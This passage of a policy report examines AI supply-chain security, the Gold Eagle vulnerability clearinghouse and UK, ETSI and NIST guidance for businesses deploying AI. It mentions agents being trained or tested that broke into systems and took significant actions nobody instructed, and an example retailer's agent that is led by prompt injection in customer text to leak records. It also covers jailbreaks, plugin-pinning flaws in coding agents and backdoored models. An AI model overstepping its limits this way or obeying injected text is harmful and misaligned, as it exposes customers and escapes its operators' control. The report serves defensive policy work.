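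The model fields include the model's name, version, producer, licence, known limitations and the earlier model it came from. They also include a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The dataset fields cover where the data came from, how it was collected and labelled, and whether it includes personal or other sensitive information. These fields add to the usual list of software components, which the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also provides for. The G7 guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that it could help companies meet some obligations under the EU's AI Act.

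The guidance distinguishes the author of a list from the producer of a component. A vendor may write the list for its own product, but an integrator or security firm can write one for software it didn't make. An outside author will probably have to leave more gaps. Under the guidance, authors write "unknown" if the producer gives no version number, or if they can't get the file they need to compute a hash.

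The author signs the list digitally, so a reader can confirm who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that the entries are true, and the guidance doesn't appoint anyone to check them. A buyer who has the product could scan it and compare the results with the list. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) notes that if a contract requires the list, any difference a buyer discovers could be a breach of that contract.

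### A list for the retailer's agent

Here the vendor produced the agent, and the integrator, who knows how it fits together, wrote the list. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author and date of the list | The integrator, 2 November 2026 |
| Stage at which the author made it | After the build |
| System and producer | Returns Assistant 4.2, from the vendor |
| Model | The frontier developer's general model; version unknown |
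| Model hash | Unknown, because the developer hosts the model |
| Model's training data | Unknown |
| Data the agent consults | The retailer's help pages; no personal data |
| Software library | Message library 2.3 |
| Tool servers | Email server 1.8; customer database server 3.0 |
| Data flow | Customer's text goes to the agent and the model; customer records go to the agent; the agent sends text to the email service |
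| Security controls | Filter on customers' text; password for changing settings |
| Known vulnerabilities | Link to the vendor's security notices |

With this list, the retailer could see within a minute that the agency's warning applies to its agent, which contains version 2.3 of the library. The data flow entry could also have helped prevent the original leak. It shows that text from strangers reaches an agent that can read customer records and send email, so an experienced buyer would ask whom the agent may email. But the security controls field records only the limits that somebody has set, so the retailer might read the whole table without noticing that nobody had restricted the recipients.

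The entry for the email server could also become incomplete without anyone editing the configuration. On Corelight's workstation, one tool server stayed at the same version for five weeks but ran with 15 different sets of components. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed, including the one that handles encryption. The configuration fixed the server's version, but whenever the launcher rebuilt the installation, it fetched current versions of the packages the server depended on. Help Net Security adds that a hijacked release may be available for only minutes or hours, so a business could install one between two weekly scans and never see it on a list.

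### Signatures and origin records

To sign a model, the developer computes the same hash of the model file and signs it with a secret key. The buyer computes the hash of the file it received and uses the developer's public key to check whether it matches the one the developer signed. If they match, the buyer has the file that the developer released.

A signed model may still be unsafe, because a developer who unknowingly trained it on poisoned data would sign it anyway. Attackers can sign files too, so a signature is useful only if the buyer checks whose it is. The Mac password stealer that Koi found, for example, had a signature with a random name and no certificate from Apple. The retailer can't check the signature on the model inside its own agent because it never receives the file.

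Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its hash. If a warning identified a poisoned model by hash alone, businesses with fine-tuned copies would find no match. They would need an origin record showing which model a copy came from, who trained it and on what data. The G7 fields for lineage and data provenance cover this information. Friedman and Leiserson warn that lineage is hard to document after someone has merged several models or retrained one extensively, and that later users may be unable to verify where the data came from. A signature on an origin record shows who made the claim, so the buyer can at least hold someone responsible.

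These checks also depend on software performing them. Coding agents let developers "pin" a plugin, which ties it to one reviewed version identified by a hash. In May 2026 the security firm AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but didn't check that they had received it, so an attacker could substitute other code. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that AIR told the four companies in June. By mid-September Anthropic and OpenAI had released patches, but Microsoft had not. Google had retired Gemini CLI without fixing it, which left existing copies exposed.

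One version of the attack works only if the code host allows branch names that look like hashes, as Bitbucket does but GitHub does not. Attackers also need control of a plugin, but that is not rare. AIR separately found 925 skills that somebody had taken over from their original maintainers, and these had reached 134,000 agents.

The documented cases come out as follows.

| Case | Would a component list have helped? | Would a signature or hash check have helped? |
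|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's hijacked package | Yes, after the warning, because users could have searched for torchtriton; before that, the name would have looked normal | Yes, if the installer had accepted only packages that PyTorch had signed |
| Malicious ClawHub skills | Only if somebody updated the list for each new skill and compared it with Koi's | Only against skills that imitate a known publisher |
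| Abandoned tool servers | No, if an agent installed one during a session | No, because the packages are genuine |
| Flaw in the MCP kits | Yes, to find products that contain a kit | No, because the kits are genuine |
| Corelight's changing tool server | Only until the next rebuild | Yes, if the launcher checked every package against a fixed set of hashes |

A component list is most useful when it names the affected component and someone has published a warning about it. A business may still miss the warning if its scanner searches only by CVE number. Glow's four flaws, for example, have no CVE numbers.

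### Whether buyers should demand lists

Friedman, who led the US government's work on software bills of materials, and Leiserson want governments to require similar lists of components for AI. They argue that vendors will have a reason to choose better components if buyers can see what is in a product. This would ease the problem that buyers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one. Some purchasers already ask for such lists. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) advises companies interested in Golden Dome, the US missile defence programme, that they will have to document components throughout their supply chains.

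Friedman and Leiserson propose introducing the requirement in stages. At first, a government contract would require the vendor to keep an inventory of its software, models, datasets, tools and services, good enough for the vendor to find out promptly whether a new flaw affects the product. An official would then have 540 days to decide the minimum contents of a shareable list, and a further 180 days to require that list in contracts.

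They don't think the G7 fields are ready for this. Vendors don't have to meet a voluntary "minimum", and they could describe "security controls" in so many ways that a buyer's software couldn't compare the answers. If governments required lists before agreeing on what they should contain, a vendor might have to present the same facts differently to each customer.

Component lists go out of date, which is one objection to requiring them. Corelight prevented this by freezing five tool servers, so that each always started with the packages on a fixed list. Over two weeks it started them 457 times, and the packages matched the list every time. But when Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. A buyer who insists on an accurate list could therefore get older and less safe code,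 unless the vendor keeps updating the product and the list together. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, reviews his own servers for vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. A vendor with 15 employees could probably automate the review, but somebody would still have to test the updates.

Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle for models than for ordinary code. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest developers keep secret their training data and which earlier models theirs were built from, so those fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields and have vendors record the gap as a "known unknown". They also suggest that a buyer with a particular concern could ask for a certificate on that point alone. For example, a European company could ask for assurance that a model's data came from places with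 data protection rules, without seeing the data. Secrecy is little reason to avoid listing libraries and tool servers, which were at fault in most of the cases above.

Critics also say that few buyers will read the lists. That is plausible for the retailer, which has no staff to compare hundreds of components with each day's warnings. Supporters partly agree. Friedman and Leiserson write that the data does not significantly improve a customer's security by itself, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that buyers need to connect a list to vulnerability scanners and security notices. A small buyer would do better to have the vendor make the comparison. The retailer's contract could require the vendor to check its own inventory against new warnings and report any match within two days. The retailer would have to trust the vendor's answer, but contract law gives the vendor a reason to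 be truthful, as do laws against false claims when the buyer is a government.

There is little direct evidence on how complete published lists of AI components are, partly because the G7 guidance is so new. Corelight's review of 35 tool servers, taken from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, offers indirect evidence. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches components from a public registry at each launch, installation or build, so a list written for one customer may be wrong for the next. Corelight reported the problem to the maintainers or the services that distribute the servers. One vendor is repackaging its server, and a company that runs an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for the problem.

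The sample is small, and Corelight chose it. It is also better evidence of how quickly lists go out of date than of what vendors originally leave out. A government that requires lists could measure the omissions itself by scanning a random sample of the products it buys, then publish how many components were missing from the vendors' lists.

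## Whether a government clearinghouse can handle flaws found by AI

A component list is useful once somebody has confirmed a flaw and published a warning about it. In 2026 the people who do that work received far more reports than usual, because AI models had made flaws much easier to find. The US government responded with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse, or central body that receives vulnerability reports, checks and ranks them, and passes them to those who must act.

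### The growth in reports

Platforms that run bounty programmes provide the clearest figures. HackerOne reports that submissions grew by 76 per cent in a year. Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* gives later figures for HackerOne and for two platforms that specialise in cryptocurrency software, HackenProof and Immunefi. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes one software company's programme on HackerOne.

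| Programme | Reports | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | Up 76 per cent, with a record in March 2026 | A year earlier |
| HackerOne, July to September 2026 | Up 22 per cent | April to June 2026 |
| HackenProof, July to September 2026 | About 6,100 a month | 2.4 times the number in December 2025 |
| Immunefi, January to September 2026 | Up 136 per cent | The same months of 2025 |
| Elastic, January to June 2026 | More than 1,390 | More than in 2024 and 2025 together |

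HackenProof's baseline is a single month, which may not have been typical. But the platforms all report an increase, and several date the surge to February. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* calls January 2026 the "human-only submission era".

HackerOne confirmed about 25 per cent of findings as exploitable, and that share held steady as the number of reports grew. A programme that used to get 100 reports, 25 of them exploitable, would now get 176, 44 of them exploitable. Its staff would also sort through 132 others instead of 75. Ng gives no comparable share for HackenProof or Immunefi.

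The platforms have responded by screening reports and the people who send them. HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identity before they submit to a bounty programme, and its AI agents close obvious spam and duplicates. HackenProof said in October that AI handled 70 per cent of its submissions without human help. Firedancer, a cryptocurrency software project, makes researchers destroy one SOL token for each report they want considered for a bounty. This discourages spam but could also deter a student who has found a real flaw.

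Large companies are finding flaws in large numbers too. In October Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in one batch, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). September's batch of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the normal monthly number. The same month, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs much of the internet. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* of 6 November reports that the model found 2,300 possible flaws, and OpenAI reproduced 1,700 of them. The model also wrote 948 working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a computer. The whole search cost about $1.2 million.

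Official analysis of these flaws may be shrinking at the same time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries. According to a post collected on home.social's *#cisa* page, NIST no longer does this for every entry and concentrates on a much narrower set. A social media post is weak evidence for the details, but if it is right, businesses that use the scores to prioritize their work will find more entries without them.

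### What the executive order created

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The order gives the clearinghouse three groups of tasks:

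- coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, so that participants don't all scan the same code;
- find vulnerabilities itself and check that they are real;
- coordinate and rank repairs, and distribute patches.

The order provides no new money. The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle in July as a system that uses the government's "existing authorities and resources" and said it had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities.

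Early accounts differed on how the clearinghouse would receive reports. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* described the intake system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), as a new platform, but it has been running since 2020. CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University uses VINCE to connect people who find flaws with suppliers, and CISA already took reports through it.

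K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains more clearly that Gold Eagle is a separate system that collects reports generated by AI and sends selected ones to VINCE. CISA's fact sheet of 14 August is consistent with this account. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the software checks reports and removes duplicates, and those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. CERT/CC can then work with the vendor on a fix as it would for any other flaw. Gold Eagle is also supposed to get confirmed information to software vendors, infrastructure operators and federal agencies faster.

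CISA leaves much to existing channels. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says that people with a conventional report should keep using VINCE directly, and that a company under attack should use the usual channels for reporting incidents. Companies also keep their own disclosure programmes. If a bank's AI model finds a flaw in the message library inside the retailer's agent, the bank could report the flaw to Gold Eagle, but the retailer should report an incident if it discovers that someone is stealing addresses through the agent.

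### Flaws in AI products

Gold Eagle handles flaws found by AI, which are mostly in ordinary software. Neither the order nor the published accounts of CISA's fact sheet mention weaknesses in AI models. A flaw in an AI product can still qualify if it is in conventional code. The connector that leaked Salesforce access tokens would have been a suitable case if an AI tool had found the bug.

It is less clear whether Gold Eagle covers the flaw in the retailer's agent. According to CISA, US law defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. The integrator gave the agent a login that opens every customer's order, which helps an attacker get round any check on who is asking. But if nobody built such a check, there may have been no control to defeat, and the same doubt arises under CISA 2015. A researcher who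 finds the problem by hand can avoid the question of Gold Eagle's scope by reporting it through VINCE, since CISA's ordinary disclosure programme covers AI.

A clearinghouse is poorly suited to handling jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Software can often recognise when two reports describe the same faulty line of code, but even a model's developer may not know whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. There is also no patch to distribute. A clearinghouse could pass the prompts to other developers for testing, but the order describes a different service.

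A 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, came closer to that service. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities of AI models to a government coordinator, who would warn the agencies able to prepare defences. A developer might report, for example, that a new model could find and exploit flaws in the Linux kernel. Gold Eagle starts later, after a model has found particular flaws.

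### Duplicate searches and false reports

Coordinating searches is meant to spread people and AI tools across the widest possible range of software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security doubts this will achieve much, because researchers outside the scheme will keep scanning whatever they like. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she predicts the smaller gain that participants may waste less computing time scanning the same targets. She told Cybersecurity Dive that the most realistic benefit was coordinating the government's own searches.

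OpenAI's kernel search shows that many people are examining the same popular code. During its ten days, other contributors patched more than 100 flaws of the same general type, and about 300 more were under public discussion. A shared list of planned searches might save the next company much of the $1.2 million. But it might also lead companies to skip searches worth running, because a different model could find flaws that the first one missed.

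Moussouris is more hopeful about checking reports. She writes that open-source maintainers are "drowning" in them, and that a clearinghouse would spare maintainers much of the work by confirming flaws and merging duplicates first. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thinks the worry about false reports is "probably a bit outdated" because organisations have become much better at sorting real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

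Both views may be right, but about different senders. OpenAI reproduced 74 per cent of its candidate flaws, and outside firms confirmed nearly all the Anthropic findings they reviewed. HackerOne, where many of the programmes are open to the public, confirmed 25 per cent of reports as exploitable flaws, a count that may leave out real but harmless bugs. Maintainers would therefore save the most effort if Gold Eagle screened reports from the public. But the order builds the clearinghouse around AI companies and infrastructure operators, some of which already check their findings well.

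Lorenc also expects most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first. He sees the clearinghouse as a place to take flaws that need national coordination. CyberScoop gives the example of Log4j, a free logging tool built into a great many products. After attackers began exploiting it in 2021, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing the affected software. A clearinghouse could help in such a case even if it received only a small fraction of all reports.

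### Too few people to check and repair

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts to handle a programme of this size. Reports could then wait weeks or months for review. If an analyst needed half a day for each confirmed flaw, OpenAI's 1,700 kernel flaws alone would occupy ten analysts for 17 weeks.

Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon that houses CERT/CC, said that automation and AI would analyse and rank reports before they reached the analysts. Elastic's experience suggests that this can work for much of the load. Its AI agent reviews a report for about $2, and in a test on some 3,300 real reports it agreed with human decisions 85 per cent of the time. At that rate, 10,000 reports would produce 1,500 disagreements. In some, the human will have been wrong, but in others the software will have closed a report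 of a serious flaw, and nobody may notice until an attacker finds the flaw. Gold Eagle would need people to recheck a sample of the closed reports, especially those about widely used software.

Faster checking also does little to help the people who write and install fixes. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made this objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, arguing that even before AI arrived, security teams had more repairs than they could complete, and that coordination doesn't supply more engineers. Moussouris compares a disclosure programme that can't process what it takes in to an animal without a digestive system.

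Anthropic's figures support them. In July, Moussouris counted 97 patches for nearly 1,600 valid flaws that the company had reported, or about 6 per cent. By November maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of a larger total, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of the later reports had not been through outside review, so the two totals aren't exactly comparable.

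At the launch, a senior administration official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would rank and fix flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A large team could relieve the maintainers who need it most, but officials didn't say how large it would be. Moussouris also wants governments to fund open-source maintainers directly and consider making commercial vendors liable for insecure software, because she thinks voluntary investment has clearly not been enough.

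### Which flaws to fix first

Nobody can fix every flaw at once, so much of Gold Eagle's value depends on how it ranks them. CISA already publishes a simple guide to priorities, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are using and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. It had more than 1,600 entries in July, and Krell noted that agencies were missing the deadlines.

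The catalogue greatly shortens the list of urgent work. Microsoft's count of CVE numbers for 2026 had passed 4,000 by October, but only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered the catalogue that year. Of the about 1,400 flaws Microsoft fixed in October, attackers were known to be exploiting only one.

But a flaw enters the catalogue only after somebody has used it in an attack, and AI companies are mostly reporting flaws that nobody is known to have used. In October, Anthropic reported a kernel flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that could let an outsider take over some Linux servers without logging in. Claude had written a working attack. The kernel's developers had a fix by the middle of the month, but on 31 October two major suppliers of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their systems as vulnerable. One researcher found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature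 and saw scanning that seemed to be looking for the flaw. Hackaday had seen no mass attacks by 6 November. A business that waited for proof of attacks might have done nothing, although it could have switched off the feature with one command and restarted the affected services.

K&L Gates notes that CISA and CERT/CC already use a method that sorts vulnerabilities by urgency without scoring them numerically. Gold Eagle could use the same method, though when the firm wrote in July, officials had not explained how it ranks vulnerabilities. Moussouris argues that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency can't all follow a single ranking, because some of the criteria depend on the organisation. For example, a flaw in the message library is urgent for a retailer whose agent reads text from strangers, but much less so for a factory that uses the library on an isolated network.

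Her objection is a good reason for the clearinghouse to send out facts along with any ranking. It could report whether a working attack exists, whether an outsider can reach the faulty part and which versions are affected. Each business could then decide what to fix first, though small organisations may have nobody to do that. Bob Costello, a former CISA official, told GovCIO Media & Research (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*) that local governments and other small operators could gain the most from shared information.

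Sector centres could do the ranking for them. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* reports that the water industry's centre takes part in Gold Eagle and plans to pass relevant information to its members. Water utilities are much more like one another than like banks, so a single ranking could suit many of them. The utilities would still have to install the fixes, and deployers are often slow to do so. In an EU survey cited in Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), 45 per cent of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

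### The Treasury, the NSA and the people who report flaws

It makes some sense for the Treasury to lead the work, because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws. Moussouris doubts whether researchers trust the Treasury, but this matters less for individual cases, because CERT/CC still runs VINCE and researchers may seldom deal with the Treasury. It is still unclear whether the Treasury will put banks' software ahead of everyone else's.

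CERT/CC's legal position offers vendors some reassurance. It is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre. Such centres must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, so a vendor can show CERT/CC a flaw without handing the information to a rival. But the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) sponsors the institute, and K&L Gates point out that such centres owe their sponsor full disclosure of their affairs, so a foreign vendor might reasonably ask what that disclosure includes.

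The NSA's involvement, like the EU's reporting rules, raises the worry that intelligence agencies may exploit unpatched flaws. The heise online article *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* objects that the order doesn't require the clearinghouse to publish what it finds, which would leave the NSA and others in control of the flaws.

The order indeed contains no such duty. But a flaw with a case in VINCE should eventually become public, because CISA's disclosure programme still lets the agency publish it when the vendor doesn't respond. If Gold Eagle discovers a flaw itself and never sends it to VINCE, no published deadline applies. The administration could answer much of the criticism by setting a deadline for every confirmed flaw and saying who may grant an exception.

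Companies have another reason to hesitate, since K&L Gates doubts that a report routed through a university's platform automatically gets the protections of CISA 2015. Gold Eagle most needs reports of flaws that have no fix yet, but Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies would be most reluctant to report those.

### A store of unpatched flaws

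If reports do arrive, the clearinghouse will hold details of many serious flaws before anyone has fixed them. Moussouris calls this a "bug jackpot", because a thief could steal them by breaking into one database instead of a thousand software projects. She has reason to worry, since keys to CISA's Amazon cloud services sat in a public code repository for six months. She attributes this to a lack of procedures for passing warnings to the right people.

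Details of unpatched flaws also leak when there is no central store. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* of 30 October describes two cases from the previous week. Somebody revealed a flaw called php2shell on a public forum a day early, and a batch of kernel flaws went to a public mailing list instead of the private one. The internet security company Akamai said that a researcher then published a reconstruction of php2shell before a patch existed, and that attempted attacks began before most administrators knew they had anything to patch.

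Each of those accidents exposed one flaw or one batch, whereas a theft from Gold Eagle could expose flaws across many industries at once. But AI companies already hold similar collections, including OpenAI's 1,700 kernel flaws and the thousands that Anthropic has reported and maintainers have yet to patch. Closing Gold Eagle would not remove those collections. Gold Eagle would add the most danger if it combined several companies' collections, which it must do to find duplicates.

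Gold Eagle can limit what a thief could steal from it. To recognise a duplicate, it needs to know which function in which program is faulty, but it doesn't need a working attack, which the finder could show only to the supplier. Withholding the attack helps less than it once did, because AI can now quickly write one from a description. The clearinghouse could also delete technical details once customers have had time to install a fix, and keep different industries' reports in separate systems. At the launch, officials were still building a way to send vulnerabilities to participants without leaking them.

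### How anyone would know that it works

By November 2026 neither the Treasury nor CISA appeared to have published how many reports Gold Eagle had received, how many flaws it had confirmed or how many fixes had followed. The White House said in July that intake had begun, but that is not evidence of results. Moussouris advised the government to record how many flaws get fixed, how long patches take and how often the same bugs return, so it could compare the figures from before and after the launch. Her measures, together with some others, would give a fair test of Gold Eagle.

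| Measurement | Sign of success | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days from a report to a confirmed flaw | The wait stays short as reports increase | Software could close difficult reports quickly |
| False and duplicate reports that reach maintainers | Fewer for each real flaw | Outsiders may send maintainers the same reports directly |
| Days from a confirmed flaw to a patch | The wait falls, including for small projects | Well-staffed companies could account for most of the improvement |
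| Days from a patch to its installation | Small operators catch up with large ones | Only operators with good records may reply |
| Share of repaired flaws that return | It falls | It may take years to show |
| Flaws attacked before a patch exists | Fewer among those reported to Gold Eagle | Victims may not notice an attack |

Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Cobalt would also want to know who takes part and how the AI models rate severity. Without that information, outsiders couldn't tell whether an improvement came from better coordination or from an easier mix of flaws.

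Comparing patching speed before and after July won't show whether Gold Eagle helped, because the surge in reports began in February and the models that find flaws and help repair them kept improving throughout the year. These changes could have made patching faster or slower regardless of Gold Eagle. It would be better to compare flaws that went through the clearinghouse with flaws that didn't, but Gold Eagle will probably receive the more dangerous ones, which suppliers hurry to fix anyway.

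Gold Eagle could use a lottery to test whether it gets fixes to customers sooner. When it has more equally urgent reports than its analysts can handle, it could choose among them at random and send the rest straight to the suppliers. The two groups would start out alike, so a lasting difference in how soon customers got a fix would probably be due to the clearinghouse. The inspectors who audited CISA's earlier sharing service could check the results. Their audit came out two years after use of that service had collapsed, so Gold Eagle would do better to publish its figures every few months.

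## Whether guidance reaches the businesses that deploy AI

A clearinghouse can distribute a fix, but it can't make a business install it or change an unsafe setting like the one that let the retailer's agent email strangers. Governments mostly rely on published guidance to get businesses to do these things. Supporters of voluntary measures expect businesses to follow clear, free advice because a leak would drive customers away, while supporters of legal duties expect most businesses never to read it.

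### What the UK Code asks of an operator

The UK's voluntary Code of Practice has 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. Each principle has numbered provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A business that ignores a requirement doesn't break the law, but it can't honestly claim to follow the Code.

The retailer and the integrator are both "system operators" under the Code, and the vendor is a "developer". The retailer is probably also a "data custodian", because it decides who may read its customer records. The UK government doesn't say in the Code how two operators of the same system should divide the work, so the retailer and the integrator would have to settle that in their contract.

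Several duties fall on operators alone. They must:

- choose controls for the risks they have identified, taking account of cost and how much risk they will accept;
- adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems;
- justify in writing any use of a poorly documented or poorly secured model or component, and share the explanation with users;
- test the system before deployment, with the developer's support;
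- tell users how the system uses and stores their data, and what its limits are;
- tell users before they update the model;
- keep logs of what the system and its users do.

Operators share many other duties with developers. The most important in the retailer's case is to give an AI system only the access to other systems and data that it needs for its job, and to assess the risk of that access. An integrator that followed this provision would not have let the agent open every customer's orders or email strangers.

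Developers must also tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators must pass this on to users. The vendor would therefore have to tell the retailer that it can't rule out prompt injection, and the retailer might then ask what a successful attack could do. Warning the retailer's staff would be useful for the same reason, but warning shoppers would probably achieve little because they can't change the agent's settings.

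Some of the Code's duties would be hard for a small operator to meet without help because they depend largely on its supplier. The operator must tell users before it updates a model, but the frontier developer may replace a hosted model without telling anyone. The Code says only that developers *should* help operators prepare for model changes, for example by offering early access or fixed versions. Operators must also re-run evaluations of released models they intend to use, but a mid-sized retailer lacks the staff and test data to do this properly.

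### The retailer's first month under the Code

The Code comes with a free guide, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the government commissioned from Sotiropoulos, a security architect. He works through four types of AI system, including a chatbot built on another company's model. One of his examples of this type is a small retail business whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. That is close to the retailer's agent, although this business develops the chatbot itself instead of buying it through a vendor and an integrator.

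The Code sets no timetable. If the retailer decided to adopt the Code before switching on the agent, it could reasonably do the work in this order.

| Week | What the retailer would do | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the agent's parts, the data it reads and the systems it connects to; remove every permission it doesn't need | The integrator, which knows the connections |
| 1 | Agree in writing which duties the integrator will carry out | The integrator |
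| 2 | Check the security of the vendor and integrator, and ask whether they follow the Code | Both |
| 2 | Record why it accepts parts nobody has documented, such as the hosted model, and what limits the danger from them | The vendor, for whatever it can disclose |
| 3 | Work out how somebody might attack the agent, including through text it reads | A security consultant, if the retailer has no specialist |
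| 3 | Test the agent, preferably with an independent tester | The vendor, which must support the test |
| 4 | Turn on logging, and write and rehearse plans for an incident and for recovery | The integrator, and the vendor for the model's logs |
| 4 | Publish an address for reports of flaws, explain the agent to customers and train staff | Nobody |

The table leaves out many of the Code's requirements for operators, which number more than 30. The table also shows why a deployer who wants to follow the guidance may still fail. The retailer can do only the work in the last row without its suppliers or a specialist. A vendor with thousands of customers may not answer the questions in week 2, and the retailer can't use the Code to force an answer, because even the provisions that say "shall" are voluntary.

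If the retailer has time to act on only one row, it should choose the first. Removing a permission takes the integrator perhaps an hour, and it works even if the vendor never replies. The Code doesn't rank its requirements by how much harm they prevent, so a shop owner reading it for the first time could spend the month on documents and leave the dangerous permission in place.

In *A review of the UK government AI security guidance*, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the controls to be difficult for smaller or less mature organisations, especially start-ups that make AI tools for clients. The guide allows some flexibility. For instance, when the Code tells organisations to do something "regularly", Sotiropoulos takes this to mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

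### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government always meant to turn the Code into an international standard, and took the text to ETSI, a European standards body in which companies have a large role. ETSI published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

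The ETSI standard's principles and provisions are almost the same as the Code's. ETSI expands the definition of a system operator to include any business responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance. It also notes that an operator can count as a deployer under the EU's AI Act, or as a provider if it changes the system. The standard remains voluntary. The technical standards meant to support the AI Act come from a different committee, though ETSI worked with that committee's members.

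In practice, buyers gain most from a separate ETSI document on how to check whether a system meets the standard. The British guide left that to standards bodies and certification companies. A retailer that can't judge a vendor's answers about security could instead ask for an assessment against the standard, if enough assessors offer one at a price the vendor will pay.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) predicts that European Standard status will bring wider adoption and lower compliance costs, but it gives no figures for either, and ETSI is promoting the standard. But governments have begun to use the text. Guidance on adopting AI securely from Ireland's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC (2026), includes an appendix on the ETSI guidelines and a worked example of a government department building a chatbot to give information to the public.

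### NIST's profile and the guidance on agents

The United States has instead started from general security guidance that many organisations already use. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the framework and explains what AI changes at each point. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The first of these includes the retailer's agent, since Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* reports that NIST gives the example of customer-service organisations using AI for first contact with customers.

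| | UK Code and European standard | NIST profile |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Final since January 2025 (Code) and December 2025 (standard) | Preliminary draft of December 2025 |
| Arrangement | By stage in the AI system's life | By security function |
| Who does what | Duties for named roles | Priorities for any organisation |
| Use of AI by attackers and defenders | Mostly outside its scope | Two of its three subjects |
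| Best suited to | A business that wants to know its own duties and its supplier's | A business that already uses NIST's framework |

The profile suits a bank with a security department, because staff can add AI to the risk register they already keep. It is less suitable for the retailer, because its six tables run to about 70 pages and it is organised by function, so a reader has to work out which tasks belong to the vendor. Megas and colleagues describe the draft as a statement of current thinking and ask whether readers would prefer separate versions for each subject. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reported that a full public draft would follow later in 2026. ETSI has mapped its requirements to the profile, so a vendor that sells in both markets need not start again.

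Neither text contains much guidance specific to agents. In October 2026, after a series of break-ins by agents that AI companies were training or testing, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. *Key Practices* recommends ten voluntary practices for highly capable agents that work on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but note that the practices may also apply to deployers.

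Several of the practices would suit the retailer whether or not its agent counts as highly capable. They include watching for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, being able to shut the agent down, and strengthening the limits on it before switching it back on. But the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The leak through the returns form would not qualify, because an attacker's instruction caused it. Deployers would need to find advice on prompt injection elsewhere.

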